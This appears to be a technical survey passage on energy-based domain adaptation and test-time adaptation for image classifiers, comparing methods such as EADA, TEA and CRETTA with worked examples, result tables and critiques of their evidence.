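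## Adapting to a new domain when source data are available

Sometimes a classifier has to label unfamiliar-looking images correctly, not just flag them. Suppose it learned to recognise objects from labelled computer renderings (the source) and must now label real photographs (the target), and the engineer has thousands of unlabelled photographs. The photographs get higher energies on average than the renderings, because training lowered the energies of the renderings more than those of other images.

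Xie and colleagues found this energy gap between the renderings and photographs of VisDA-2017. They use it to measure shift and to choose which photographs a person should label, and they train the model to reduce it. They found that the two energy distributions nearly coincide after training on labels from both domains. This fits their interpretation of the gap but is weak evidence for it, since training on a photograph's label usually lowers that photograph's energy anyway.

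### The gap as a measure of shift

The number of wrong labels can't be determined from the size of the energy gap between source and target. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a point (a, b) logits of a and -a. In the source, one class is at (3, 0) and the other at (-3, 0), so the classifier gets both right. The target is the same data rotated around the origin, and the two classes have equal energies at any angle of rotation.

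| Rotation | First class moves to | Energy | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (3, 0) | -3.00 | 100% |
| 60° | (1.5, 2.6) | -1.55 | 100% |
| 120° | (-1.5, 2.6) | -1.55 | 0% |
| 180° | (-3, 0) | -3.00 | 0% |

The gap is the same at 60° and 120°, but the classifier is entirely right at 60° and entirely wrong at 120°. At 180° there is no gap and every label is wrong. Xie and colleagues illustrate their method with a rotated two-class problem, in which the source-trained classifier mislabelled 52.0% of the target points. After three rounds of labelling 2% of the points, the error was 8.5% when the points were chosen at random and 1.0% when they were chosen with their method.

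A measure of shift should be tested against the outcome it is supposed to predict. *PAS* (2026) does this for a different score, which estimates how well a source domain or pretrained model will adapt before adaptation is run. On four benchmarks, the score correlated highly with accuracy after adaptation and in most cases picked the best source domain. Xie and colleagues report no such comparison for the energy gap.

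### Energy-based Active Domain Adaptation

In active domain adaptation, a person labels a small share of the target images, and the algorithm chooses which ones. Xie and colleagues' method, EADA, uses energy both in training and in this choice. The training loss is cross-entropy on all labelled images, from either domain, plus an alignment loss on each unlabelled target image:

alignment loss = γ × max(0, E(x) - Δ)

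Here Δ is the mean energy of the source images and γ is 0.01. If Δ is -10, a photograph with an energy of -7 has a penalty of 3γ, and one at -11 has none. Recomputing Δ over the whole source set at every step would be slow, so EADA keeps a moving average:

Δ_new = λ × Δ_old + (1 - λ) × mean energy of the current source batch

The weight λ is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each step. Xie and colleagues found that this works about as well as averaging over the full source set.

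The loss does not quite match the two distributions, because minimising it completely would put every photograph's energy at or below the source average. If three renderings have energies of -12, -10 and -8, their mean is -10, and the loss penalises a photograph at -8 even though one of the renderings has the same energy.

Each labelling round chooses 1% of the target images in two steps:

1. Keep the half of the unlabelled target images with the highest free energy.
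2. Of these, label the 2% with the smallest margin between the two lowest class energies, which is the same as the margin between the two largest logits.

Suppose there are four photographs, and the budget allows one label.

| Photograph | Logits | Energy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2, 1 | -10.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 4, 3.8, 1 | -4.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 5, 1, 0 | -5.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 9, 8.9, 1 | -9.6 | 0.1 |

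The first step keeps B and C, and the second chooses B. D has the smallest margin, but its energy is low, so EADA treats it as similar to the source and leaves it out. On VisDA-2017, the first round keeps about 27,700 of the 55,388 photographs and labels 554 of them. The whole selection takes 0.9 seconds, compared with 2.9 minutes for CLUE, an earlier method that clusters the target features and labels images near the cluster centres.

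### Results with 5% of the target labelled

After five rounds, 5% of the target images are labelled. For VisDA-2017 that is about 230 photographs for each of its 12 classes. For Office-Home it is only about three images per class, because the dataset's 15,500 images are divided among 65 kinds of object and four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs). Office-31 has images of 31 kinds of object from an online shop, a webcam and a digital camera. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all pairs of domains for Office-Home and Office-31.

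| Method | VisDA-2017 | Office-Home | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only, no adaptation | 44.7 | 58.3 | 80.0 |
| Random choice | 78.1 | 65.8 | 86.7 |
| Smallest margin in class probability | 81.3 | 68.2 | 88.9 |
| CLUE | 85.2 | 72.5 | 89.5 |
| EADA | 88.3 | 76.7 | 93.2 |

Most of the improvement on VisDA-2017 comes from having labels. Labelling randomly chosen images raises accuracy by 33.4 points over the source-only network, and EADA adds another 10.2. On Office-Home, where labels are scarcer, EADA's gain over random choice is larger than random choice's gain over the source-only network. Xie and colleagues test on the whole target domain, so the reported accuracies include the labelled images. If the network classifies all of those correctly, EADA's accuracy on the other 95% is 87.7% on VisDA-2017 and 75.5% on Office-Home.

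The method was also tested on driving scenes, where it adapted a network from images of the video game GTA V to street photographs in the Cityscapes collection. With every pixel labelled in 5% of the photographs (about 149), the network performed nearly as well as one trained on all the labels.

### How much of the gain comes from energy

Xie and colleagues removed each selection step in turn.

| Choice of images | VisDA-2017 | Office-Home | Office-31 |
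|---|---|---|---|
| Highest energy only | 85.7 | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| Smallest margin only | 86.6 | 74.7 | 90.8 |
| Both steps | 88.3 | 76.7 | 93.2 |

Choosing by energy alone gave the worst results of the three options on every dataset, and adding the energy step to the margin step gained about two points. The share kept in the first step mattered little, and accuracy on VisDA-2017 stayed between 87.1% and 88.3% for shares from 10% to 75%.

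The alignment loss probably contributes more. The margin-only version of EADA scored 86.6% on VisDA-2017 and 74.7% on Office-Home, whereas the ordinary margin method in the earlier table, which has no alignment loss, scored 81.3% and 68.2%. The comparison is inexact because one margin rule uses logits and the other probabilities, and because Xie and colleagues copied some of the baseline figures from an earlier paper. In their ablation on Office-Home, removing the loss also lowered accuracy.

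*Certainty and Uncertainty Guided Active Domain Adaptation* (Safaei, VS and Patel, 2025) combined several selection rules with the same two additions: confident predictions used as extra labels, and SENTRY, an adaptation loss that needs no target labels. On Office-Home, the additions raised the accuracy of random selection from 67.9% to 72.4%, almost exactly what CLUE achieved without them (72.5%). They raised CLUE to 74.7%. SENTRY with no target labels reached 69.6%, more than labelling a random 5% of the target data without SENTRY. A paper that compares a new selection rule plus a new loss with old rules that lack the loss will therefore overstate the value of the rule.

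The images a network gets wrong are not always the best ones to label, because some are odd images that teach it little about the rest. In EADA's first round, the network had mislabelled 70.2% of the chosen images. The figure was 83.6% for AADA, which chooses images that a separate network recognises as belonging to the target, and 36.8% for CLUE. Yet AADA finished with an accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 85.2% for CLUE.

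The appendix gives little evidence about the alignment loss without target labels. It reports that, by two standard measures, source and target features were closer together after EADA on one Office-31 task, but that network was trained with target labels. There is no accuracy table for the alignment loss alone.

### Later results with the same budget

*Propensity-driven Uncertainty Learning for Sample Exploration in Source-Free Active Domain Adaptation* (2025) reran EADA's published code and got 86.5% on VisDA-2017 and 76.4% on Office-Home, slightly below the originally reported figures, possibly because of different hardware. The paper's own method, ProULearn, reached 91.8% and 79.0% with the same 5% budget and no access to the source data. ProULearn gives priority to images that lie in dense regions of the target data and whose neighbours get uncertain predictions, and it avoids outliers,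 whereas EADA looks for images unlike the source.

The same comparison includes methods that use no target labels. The best of them reached 88.1% on VisDA-2017, above the rerun EADA, and 73.5% on Office-Home, below it. The VisDA-2017 figures are only roughly comparable, because label-free studies usually average accuracy over classes and EADA's test accuracy includes the labelled images. Still, labelling images selected by energy gave little benefit over a good label-free method on VisDA-2017, and more on Office-Home.

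### Self-training with an energy term

Self-training uses the classifier's own predictions in place of a person's labels. Each round has two steps:

1. Run the classifier on the target images and keep its most confident predictions for each class as pseudo-labels.
2. Retrain the network on the labelled source images and the pseudo-labelled target images.

If the classifier confidently takes a van for a bus, retraining reinforces the mistake. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Constraining Pseudo-label in Self-training Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Energy-based Model*, therefore add a term that does not depend on the pseudo-label. For each target image the loss becomes:

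cross-entropy with the pseudo-label + α × E(x)

The experiments set α to 1, and accuracy changed little for values between 0.8 and 1.1. The energy term is the same for every label, so it affects only the retraining, not which pseudo-labels the first step chooses. A second version replaces the two terms with one, -log Σ_k q_k exp(f_k(x)), where q_k is the probability that the previous round's network assigned to class k. This version has no α to choose and performed about as well.

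Kong and colleagues added the first version to two existing methods, CBST and CRST. CBST is self-training with class-balanced pseudo-labels, and CRST also makes the pseudo-labels less certain. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and mean intersection over union (mIoU) for the street scenes. mIoU divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class by the total area they cover, then averages over classes.

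| Task | CBST | CBST with energy | CRST | CRST with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA-2017 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| Office-31 | 85.8 | 87.4 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| GTA V to Cityscapes | 45.6 | 47.8 | 46.6 | 48.5 |

The gains are consistent, at about two points. On VisDA-2017 they are several times the standard deviation over five runs (0.5 to 0.7). The comparison is a fair test of the energy term because the rest of the method stays the same.

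In the published accuracies for individual classes, adding energy to CBST raised cars from 50.4% to 68.6% and buses from 58.3% to 68.5%, but lowered skateboards from 88.4% to 84.3% and trucks from 68.4% to 67.5%. By these figures, cars and buses account for about three quarters of the gain. The class figures for CBST with energy average 78.1%, but the same table gives 77.0%, so one of the two is wrong.

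Newer label-free methods have improved substantially on these results. On VisDA-2017, one reaches 88.1%, about eight points above CRST with the energy term, though the two methods differ in many ways besides energy.

### Filtering pseudo-labels by energy

Energy can also decide which pseudo-labels to trust. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Pseudo-Label Refining for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, do this with only the trained source model and the unlabelled target images, for cases where privacy rules keep the source data out of reach. Their method has three parts:

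1. Group the target images into clusters, using each image's energy score as a weight, and give all the images in a cluster the label that the classifier predicts most often there.
2. Compare each image's energy score with a threshold for its class, and train with cross-entropy only on the images that pass.
3. For the images that fail, train the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image.

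The threshold for a class is the average energy score of all target images, multiplied by that class's average and divided by the highest class average. If the overall average is 10 and the averages for cat, dog and fox are 12, 9 and 6, the thresholds are 10, 7.5 and 5. A score of 6 is therefore high enough for a fox photograph but not for a cat photograph. A single threshold of 10 would discard most fox photographs, and the model would gradually lose its ability to recognize foxes during self-training.

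Meng and colleagues define the energy as the log-sum-exp without a minus sign, but they accept images whose energy is below a negative threshold. If the scores are positive, no image would pass. The rule makes sense only if the energies are free energies, which include the minus sign, so anyone implementing the method should check the signs.

On Office-Home, accuracy rose from 59.6% for the starting network to 70.6% after adding the clustering, 72.0% after the energy thresholds and 73.2% after the third part. The thresholds contributed 1.4 points. The clustering also uses energy, but the ablation does not separate energy's contribution from that of the clusters. The ablation also does not include the same class thresholds with softmax confidence, so it doesn't show that energy is the better filter.

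The full method reached an average accuracy of 85.6% on VisDA-2017, compared with 82.9% for SHOT, a common source-free baseline. But its accuracy on trucks was 56.9%, slightly below SHOT's 58.2%.

### Choosing which prediction teaches the other

A segmentation network labels every pixel of a street scene. Depth estimates can help it distinguish a wall from a road, but they are poor in places, so combining them with image features can also make predictions worse. In *Energy-based Domain-Adaptive Segmentation with Depth Guidance* (2024), Zhu, Hu and colleagues predict each pixel's label twice, with and without the depth features. They compute the free energy of both predictions and train the one with the higher energy to imitate the other. If a pixel's logits are (2, 1) without depth and (5, 1) with it, the energies are -2.31 and -5.02, so the prediction without depth is trained to imitate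 the one with depth.

When adapting from GTA V to Cityscapes, the network reached an mIoU of 53.4% without either addition. The energy check alone raised this to 54.9%. The other addition, which brings the depth features closer to the image features before combining them, raised it to 57.1% alone, and the two together reached 57.7%. The energy check therefore added 1.5 points by itself but only 0.6 on top of the other addition.

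Even the 1.5-point gain is doubtful, because it comes from only two classes. The score for motorcycles rose from 12.4 to 38.4 and for bicycles from 32.6 to 55.2, while the other 17 classes lost about one point on average. Neither the segmentation part of the check nor the depth part moved motorcycles from about 12 on its own, so an unusual training run could explain the jump. Zhu and colleagues also train their networks for 250,000 iterations and then for another 50,000 with the check, and it is unclear from the ablation whether the baseline got the extra iterations.

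The feature fusion uses a different energy, borrowed from Hopfield networks, which is low when a feature vector resembles a set of stored ones. Each update lowers it by moving the depth features towards the image features. One update gave an mIoU of 57.1% and two gave 57.3%, but three gave 54.0% and four gave 39.2%. Zhu and colleagues explain that repeated updates remove the geometric information that made depth useful. Lowering this energy can therefore make the two sets of features more similar by removing useful differences between them.

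### Lower energy without better labels

Adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its predictions, so training can close the energy gap without improving any labels. Logits of (2, 1) and (5, 4) both give the first class a probability of 0.73, but their energies are -2.31 and -5.31. A network that learned to add 3 to every logit on photographs, and nothing on renderings, would close an energy gap of 3 without changing any photograph's predicted label. This would not increase the cross-entropy loss on the source, and a network can easily tell photographs from renderings.

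In EADA, several things make such a pure offset less likely. The alignment loss stops acting on an image once its energy reaches the source average, the loss has a small weight, and weight decay pulls the mean logit towards the same value for all images. A small step on the loss also raises each logit in proportion to the probability of its class, so the logits rise unequally. For logits of (2, 1), the first rises by 0.73 units for every 0.27 the second rises.

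If all the classes tie, a gradient step on the alignment loss raises every logit by the same amount, so the prediction stays undecided. If the network is confident, nearly all the increase goes to the class that already scores highest, whether or not that class is right. The alignment loss therefore helps when most target predictions are already correct, and otherwise reinforces errors. In EADA, only the labelled target images can correct the network's confident errors.

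The offset is a more serious problem in Kong and colleagues' loss. Cross-entropy with a pseudo-label y equals -f_y(x) - E(x), so adding E(x) with α = 1 leaves just -f_y(x). Training can lower this without limit by raising f_y(x), and nothing in the loss lowers the logits of the other classes. Kong and colleagues assume in their convergence argument that the energy term cannot fall below zero, but it is -2.31 for logits of (2, 1). The Langevin sampling they adopt from the joint energy-based model can restrain this, because a constant added to the energies of both real and generated images cancels. An implementation that skips the sampling to save computation loses this protection. Even with sampling, the energy term only makes target images more probable than generated ones, whatever their classes.

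Meng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues do not train the network to lower free energy, so the network gains nothing directly from an offset. Offsets can still distort their comparisons. The class thresholds depend on ratios between scores, which have no meaning when the zero point is arbitrary. If every score in the cat, dog and fox example rises by 100, the fox threshold becomes 104.1, and a fox photograph that scored 4.5 and failed now scores 104.5 and passes. In the segmentation example, adding 4 to the logits without depth gives (6, 5) and an energy of -6.31, so that prediction, with a probability of 0.73, would teach the one with a probability of 0.98.

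Ruling out offsets would not be enough, because two classes can swap places. In the 180° rotation, all the energies match even though every predicted label is wrong. *Energy-Based Test Sample Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2023) addresses a related problem. It moves target images towards the source by lowering their energy, but an image might lose its class information during these updates, so the method adds a variable that preserves it.

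### Evidence that the classes line up

An engineer can test for an offset without labels by subtracting each image's mean logit from its logits before computing the energy. The logits (2, 1) and (5, 4) both become (0.5, -0.5), with an energy of -0.81. If adaptation closed the gap in the ordinary energies but not in the centred ones, the network learned an offset. If it closed both gaps, the predictions have become sharper, though they may still be wrong.

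Measures of distance between whole domains have the same limit. Xie and colleagues report two such measures. The A-distance reflects how easily a classifier can tell source features from target features, and the maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of the two sets of features under a chosen kernel. Both could be close to zero if the target's cats had features like the source's dogs and the target's dogs had features like the source's cats, in equal numbers. Computing the distances separately for each class would reveal the swap, but only with true labels for some target images. Pseudo-labels would not reveal it, because the network would label the cats as dogs.

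Kong and colleagues compare the share of target images that the network assigns to each class with the true share. This can reveal a class that has absorbed images from others, but the shares would still match if the network swapped two classes of equal size.

The most direct evidence is accuracy for each class on target images that were not used in training or selection. *Improving Category-Aware Active Domain Adaptation via Uncertainty-Guided Region Coverage* (2026) reports accuracy averaged over categories. This average can differ greatly from overall accuracy when classes are unequal in size. If 90% of the target photographs show cats and the network calls everything a cat, overall accuracy is 90%, but the average over cats, dogs and foxes is 33%. Even a class average can hide a total failure on one class. Zhu and colleagues' best network has an mIoU of 57.7% but scores 0.0 on trains.

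To attribute an improvement to the energy term, the engineer also has to train the same method without it, using the same labels and number of iterations, and several random seeds. With 100 labelled photographs per class, a measured class accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a class that has collapsed or swapped with another, but confirming a gain of 1.5 points takes a few thousand labelled photographs.

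## Adapting a deployed model on unlabelled test inputs

A deployed classifier sometimes has to adapt while in use. For example, fog may change the photographs it receives, which arrive in batches and need labels immediately. The engineer may not have the training images, because privacy rules protect them or the company that released the model kept them. Test-time adaptation updates the model on each batch as it arrives, usually with a single training step, and carries the changes over to the next batch.

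Much of the benefit of adaptation doesn't require a training step. A batch normalisation layer subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, using values stored during training. Fog, for example, changes the channels' means and spreads, so the stored values no longer fit. Recomputing them from the test batch, a method called BN Adapt, removes part of the shift. *TEA* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. At the highest level, BN Adapt raised the network's accuracy from 56.47% to 79.56%. An adaptation loss has to exceed 79.56% to justify its extra computation.

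### Entropy minimisation

TENT, a method from 2020, is the usual baseline. It recomputes the normalisation statistics in the same way, then trains a scale and a shift for each normalised channel to lower the entropy of the predictions:

H(x) = -Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it is highest when all the classes tie. For the photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the entropy is 0.83. A gradient step of size η directly on the logits changes each one by:

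change in f_k = η p_k (log p_k + H)

The cat logit rises by 0.28η, and the dog and fox logits each fall by 0.14η. The logit of the most probable class always rises unless all the classes tie. The formula doesn't use a label, so the probability of "cat" increases even if the photograph shows a fox.

Entropy minimisation does little harm when the predictions are mostly right. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the usual motivation, that many shifts lower a model's confidence without changing the class it predicts. However, entropy minimisation worsens calibration, meaning that confidence no longer matches accuracy. Suppose the classifier gives 100 foggy photographs a top probability of 0.70 each and classifies 70 of them correctly. If entropy minimisation raises the probabilities to 0.95 and corrects five predictions, accuracy rises to 75%, but confidence now exceeds accuracy by 20 points.

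The expected calibration error (ECE) measures this gap. To compute it, one groups the predictions by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. Han, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation*, measured an ECE of 4.85% for BN Adapt and 5.49% for TENT on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, although TENT was more accurate (87.84% against 85.46%).

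One remedy is to train on fewer images. EATA extends entropy minimisation by using only reliable, non-redundant predictions and adding a safeguard against forgetting (*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, 2026). In Han and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, EATA's accuracy matched BN Adapt's to two decimal places, so its filter probably excluded almost every image.

### Test-time Energy Adaptation

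Yuan and colleagues' method, Test-time Energy Adaptation (TEA), changes the model's energies instead of training on its label probabilities. It treats the classifier as an energy-based model and processes each batch in four steps:

1. Start with images of random noise and move each one through 20 Langevin steps towards lower energy.
2. Compute the average energy of the test images and of the generated images.
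3. Take a gradient step that lowers the first average and raises the second, changing only the normalisation layers, which hold about 1% of the parameters.
4. Label the test images with the updated model.

The loss is the difference between the two averages:

loss = E(x_test) - E(x_generated)

This is contrastive divergence with test images in place of training data. If the loss did not subtract the average energy of the generated images, the network could keep lowering it by adding a constant to every logit. Suppose the test images have an average energy of -5 and the generated images -6, so the loss is 1. Adding 3 to every logit changes these energies to -8 and -9, and the loss is still 1. The loss falls only if the test images' energy falls relative to that of the generated images.

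The protection is incomplete, because an offset that applied to foggy photographs but not to generated images would still lower the loss. Yuan and colleagues later found that samples from a classifier that has not yet adapted look like meaningless noise, so the network can easily learn to tell them from the photographs.

The second term also has to protect against overconfidence, because lowering energy favours the leading class, as it does in EADA. Yuan and colleagues argue that energy avoids overconfidence because it doesn't normalise over the classes. For the photograph above, however, a step of size η on the energy alone raises the probability of "cat" by 0.103η, slightly more than the 0.094η from a step on the entropy.

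The table gives Yuan and colleagues' accuracies at the highest severity. CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C apply the same corruptions to datasets with 100 and 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.47 | 35.39 | 21.21 |
| BN Adapt | 79.56 | 60.06 | 27.74 |
| TENT | 81.41 | 63.09 | 26.31 |
| TEA | 83.34 | 65.10 | 31.67 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the new statistics account for 23 of the 27 percentage points of accuracy that TEA gained. The energy loss also helps by itself. A network with group normalisation tests this better, because it computes its statistics within each image and BN Adapt has no effect on it. Averaged over all severities of CIFAR-10-C, such a network had an accuracy of 78.71% without adaptation, 77.29% with TENT and 83.05% with TEA.

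TEA can leave a model less accurate than it was before adaptation. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. A network trained on the cartoons labelled 42.69% of the photographs correctly without adaptation, 28.68% with BN Adapt and 36.05% with TEA. TEA recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the new normalisation statistics, but it would have been better not to adapt the model.

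Yuan and colleagues also report that accuracy improved most on the corruptions for which energy fell most. This is weak evidence that lowering energy improves accuracy, because severe corruption both raises the starting energy and leaves more errors to correct.

### A reference from the test batch

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Energy Alignment for Accelerating Test-Time Adaptation*, start from an identity that links entropy to energy:

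H(x) = Σ_k p_k E(x, k) - E(x)

Here E(x, k) is minus the logit of class k. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the first term is -1.58 and E(x) is -2.41, which gives 0.83 again. Minimising entropy pushes the first term down, but it pushes the free energy E(x) up, because E(x) is subtracted. Choi and colleagues conclude that the entropy loss can hinder adaptation, because photographs from a new domain start with higher energies than the source images and the loss closes this gap too slowly.

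An entropy step taken directly on the logits never raises the energy. On the example photograph, it lowers the energy by 0.14η, compared with 0.51η for a step on the energy itself. The difference is larger for confident predictions. With logits of 10, 2 and 1, the entropy step raises the cat logit by only 0.004η, while the energy step raises it by almost η.

Their method, AEA, adds an energy term to the entropy loss. It takes the test images with the lowest energies in each batch as stand-ins for source images, and their average energy becomes the reference E_ref. Each test image then has the penalty:

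log(1 + exp(E(x) - E_ref))

If a batch has energies of -12, -10, -6 and -4 and the lower half is the reference, E_ref is -11, the mean of -12 and -10. The image at -4 then has a penalty of 7.0, and the image at -12 has a penalty of 0.31. A second loss uses the classifier's weights to keep the relations between classes as they were in the source domain, so that each image moves towards a suitable class. AEA doesn't need generated images or source images. However, E_ref falls as the batch's energies fall, so there is no fixed level at which they should stop.

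*Rethinking Entropy in Test-Time Adaptation* also finds that minimising entropy does not guarantee lower energy. Its method, ReTTA, uses sliced score matching, which needs no Langevin samples, to lower the energy of test images, and adds a cross-entropy loss with the predicted class as the label. This loss can reinforce the model's mistakes, as self-training does.

### Comparing test images with source images

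Han and colleagues' method, CRETTA, replaces the generated images with real ones from a small buffer of source data. It keeps a frozen copy of the source model, with density q(x), and describes the adapted model as a correction to it:

p(x) = q(x) exp(-R(x) / β) / Z

R is the residual energy, which covers only the difference between the two domains, and β is a positive constant. Each test image x_t forms a pair with a source image x_s, and the loss for the pair is log(1 + exp(-l)), where:

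l = β × ([E_0(x_t) - E_0(x_s)] - [E(x_t) - E(x_s)])

E_0 is the energy under the frozen model and E the energy under the adapting one. The first bracket is the original energy gap between the two images, and the second is the current gap. Each model's Z appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both cancel and no sampling is needed.

With β = 1, a pair might develop as follows.

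| Model | Source image | Test image | Gap | l | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | -10 | -5 | 5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After adaptation | -10 | -7 | 3 | 2 | 0.127 |

If the energies of both images had fallen by 2, the gap would still be 5 and the loss 0.693, so a constant offset does not lower the loss. As with TEA, an offset that affected only test images would still lower it.

The gradient for each pair has a weight of 1 / (1 + exp(l)), which depends only on how much the energy gap between the test image and the source image has shrunk. In the example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 as the gap shrinks by 2, although the test image's energy is still 3 above the source image's. A pair that started with a gap of 20 would also have a weight of 0.12 after its gap shrank by 2. The falling weight limits how far the model moves from the source model.

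On CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, removing the frozen model's energies from the loss lowered accuracy from 64.52% to 60.02% but improved ECE from 7.99% to 5.93%. Removing the source images, so that training only lowered the energy of test images, raised ECE to 11.61%, worse than TENT's 8.93%. In that version, the average energy of the test images fell by 2.28 over 50 batches, compared with 0.21 for the full method, and calibration worsened as it fell. Lower energy alone is therefore not a sign of better adaptation.

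The gradient weights that Han and colleagues logged also complicate their explanation. On CIFAR-100-C the average weight rose from 0.49 in the first batch to 0.61 in the fiftieth. A weight above 0.5 means the energy gap is wider than under the source model, so for many pairs the energies had moved the wrong way. Accuracy was still 3.78 points higher than with BN Adapt, so a smaller energy gap can't be the whole reason for the gain.

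The buffer normally holds 10% of the source data, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. Reducing it to 1% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 0.3 points. The buffer doesn't have to contain source images, which helps when the source data are private. For the CIFAR-100 network, a buffer of CIFAR-10 images gave 64.97% accuracy, slightly better than a buffer of CIFAR-100 images, and sketches from PACS gave 63.74%. These results suggest that the buffer mainly supplies low-energy images rather than representing the source distribution.

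### Accuracy, calibration and cost

Han and colleagues compared the methods on the same pretrained networks, using batches of 200 images for the two CIFAR datasets and 1,000 for TinyImageNet-C. The relative error in the table is a method's error divided by the unadapted model's error on the same corruption, averaged over the 15 corruptions and scaled so that the unadapted model scores 100. All figures are for the highest corruption severity, and lower is better.

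| Method | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C error | CIFAR-100-C ECE | TinyImageNet-C error | TinyImageNet-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100 | 10.18 | 100 | 17.71 | 100 | 16.17 |
| BN Adapt | 87.44 | 4.85 | 86.61 | 8.32 | 94.39 | 13.66 |
| TENT | 73.91 | 5.49 | 78.94 | 8.93 | 94.03 | 13.82 |
| AEA | 71.69 | 5.09 | 78.79 | 9.16 | 93.97 | 13.82 |
| TEA | 73.18 | 3.83 | 80.47 | 7.68 | 93.84 | 13.84 |
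| CRETTA | 71.25 | 4.15 | 78.39 | 7.99 | 93.20 | 13.52 |

CRETTA has the lowest error on all three datasets, and TEA has the best calibration on the two CIFAR sets. The differences in accuracy are small. On CIFAR-10-C, CRETTA labelled 88.30% of the images correctly and TENT 87.84%. On TinyImageNet-C, CRETTA reached 40.30%, compared with 39.60% for BN Adapt, which needs no training. Only CRETTA had better calibration than BN Adapt there. Han and colleagues averaged over three random seeds but gave no standard deviations. They also chose CRETTA's learning rate, β and image augmentation separately for each dataset, which would be hard to do with only unlabelled images.

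Relative errors from different papers are not comparable. Yuan and colleagues report 43.69 for TEA on CIFAR-10-C, against 73.18 here, mainly because their unadapted network was much less accurate (56.47% against 81.73%) and so had more room for improvement. They also found TENT's calibration worse than the unadapted model's on CIFAR-10, whereas Han and colleagues found it much better on the corrupted images.

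On ImageNet-C, with a thousand classes and batches of 64, the ranking changes.

| Measure | TENT | TEA | CRETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, highest severity | 37.39 | 31.60 | 37.05 |
| Accuracy, all severities | 43.78 | 38.72 | 43.54 |
| ECE, highest severity | 7.75 | 8.39 | 4.43 |
| ECE, all severities | 4.85 | 7.21 | 2.69 |

TENT is slightly more accurate than CRETTA here, but CRETTA is better calibrated. TEA is worse than TENT on both measures. Even the best calibrated of the three methods may not be calibrated well enough for use. On PACS at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, CRETTA had the lowest ECE, but it was still 35.99%, so its confidence was far from its accuracy.

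TEA's Langevin steps make it expensive. Han and colleagues measured the following on CIFAR-10-C.

| Method | Billions of operations | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 131.5 | 444 |
| TENT | 132.6 | 1,546 |
| CRETTA | 527.4 | 2,652 |
| TEA | 4,335.8 | 3,465 |

By this count, TEA needs 33 times as many operations as the unadapted model and CRETTA needs four times as many. *MITA* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a factor of only four for TEA. That figure probably covers a single Langevin step, since the same table shows the operation count of the paper's new method doubling between one step and five. Both counts also give TENT almost the same number of operations as the unadapted model, so they seem to leave out gradient computation. Running time is a better guide. For 200 images, *MITA* reports 0.03 seconds without adaptation, 0.07 with TENT and 0.24 with TEA.

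### Moving the input instead of the model

The reverse procedure keeps the model fixed and changes the input to look more like source data. *Energy-Based Test Sample Adaptation for Domain Generalization* changes features instead of pixels. Before deployment, it trains a classifier and a separate energy network for each of several labelled source domains. Training lowers the energy of a domain's own features and raises the energy of features from another domain that Langevin steps have moved towards it.

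At test time, each image goes through these steps:

1. Compute the image's features and estimate from them a variable that describes its class. This variable then stays fixed.
2. Take 20 Langevin steps that lower the features' energy, given that variable.
3. Classify the moved features.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each source domain and average the predictions.

Adaptation raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on PACS from 83.33% to 84.92%, with three domains as the source and the fourth as the target. It also raised accuracy in detecting rumours in tweets from 75.4% to 76.5%. These gains are modest, but the method works on one input at a time, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

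With art paintings as the target, accuracy improved for about 80 adaptation steps and then declined slightly. When the researchers computed the class variable from the average features of the image's true class, accuracy levelled off after 100 steps instead of declining. The decline therefore probably occurred because the features drifted towards low-energy regions belonging to other classes.

A separate energy network can also guide changes to the model. *ETA* (2025) adapts models that estimate a full depth map from an image and a few measured depths. It trains the energy network to output values near 0 for depth-map patches that fit the source data and near 1 for erroneous patches. At test time, it updates the depth model to lower these values while keeping the map smooth and close to the measured depths. This energy is closer to an error detector's output than to a density. *Progressive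 Test Time Energy Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) applies energy adaptation to scans, where imaging protocols and patients differ between hospitals.

MITA, short for Meet-In-The-Middle Test-Time Adaptation, changes both the model and the input. It adapts one copy of the classifier as TEA does and trains a second copy the same way for longer. It then adjusts each test image to lower its energy under the second copy, without adding random noise, and classifies the result with the first copy. Yuan and colleagues use two copies because long training on energy helps the model capture the distribution of test images but makes it classify less accurately.

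In MITA's ablation on images with impulse noise, moving the inputs along the energy gradient of an unadapted classifier left accuracy at 27.06%, compared with 27.07% for no adaptation. The gradient mostly points towards the class that the model already predicts, so following it seldom changes the label. Adapting only the model gave 70.94%, and adapting both gave 72.18%. Averaged over all corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, MITA reached 83.87% and TEA 83.33%, but MITA took about twice as long as TEA with one Langevin step and more than four times as long with five.

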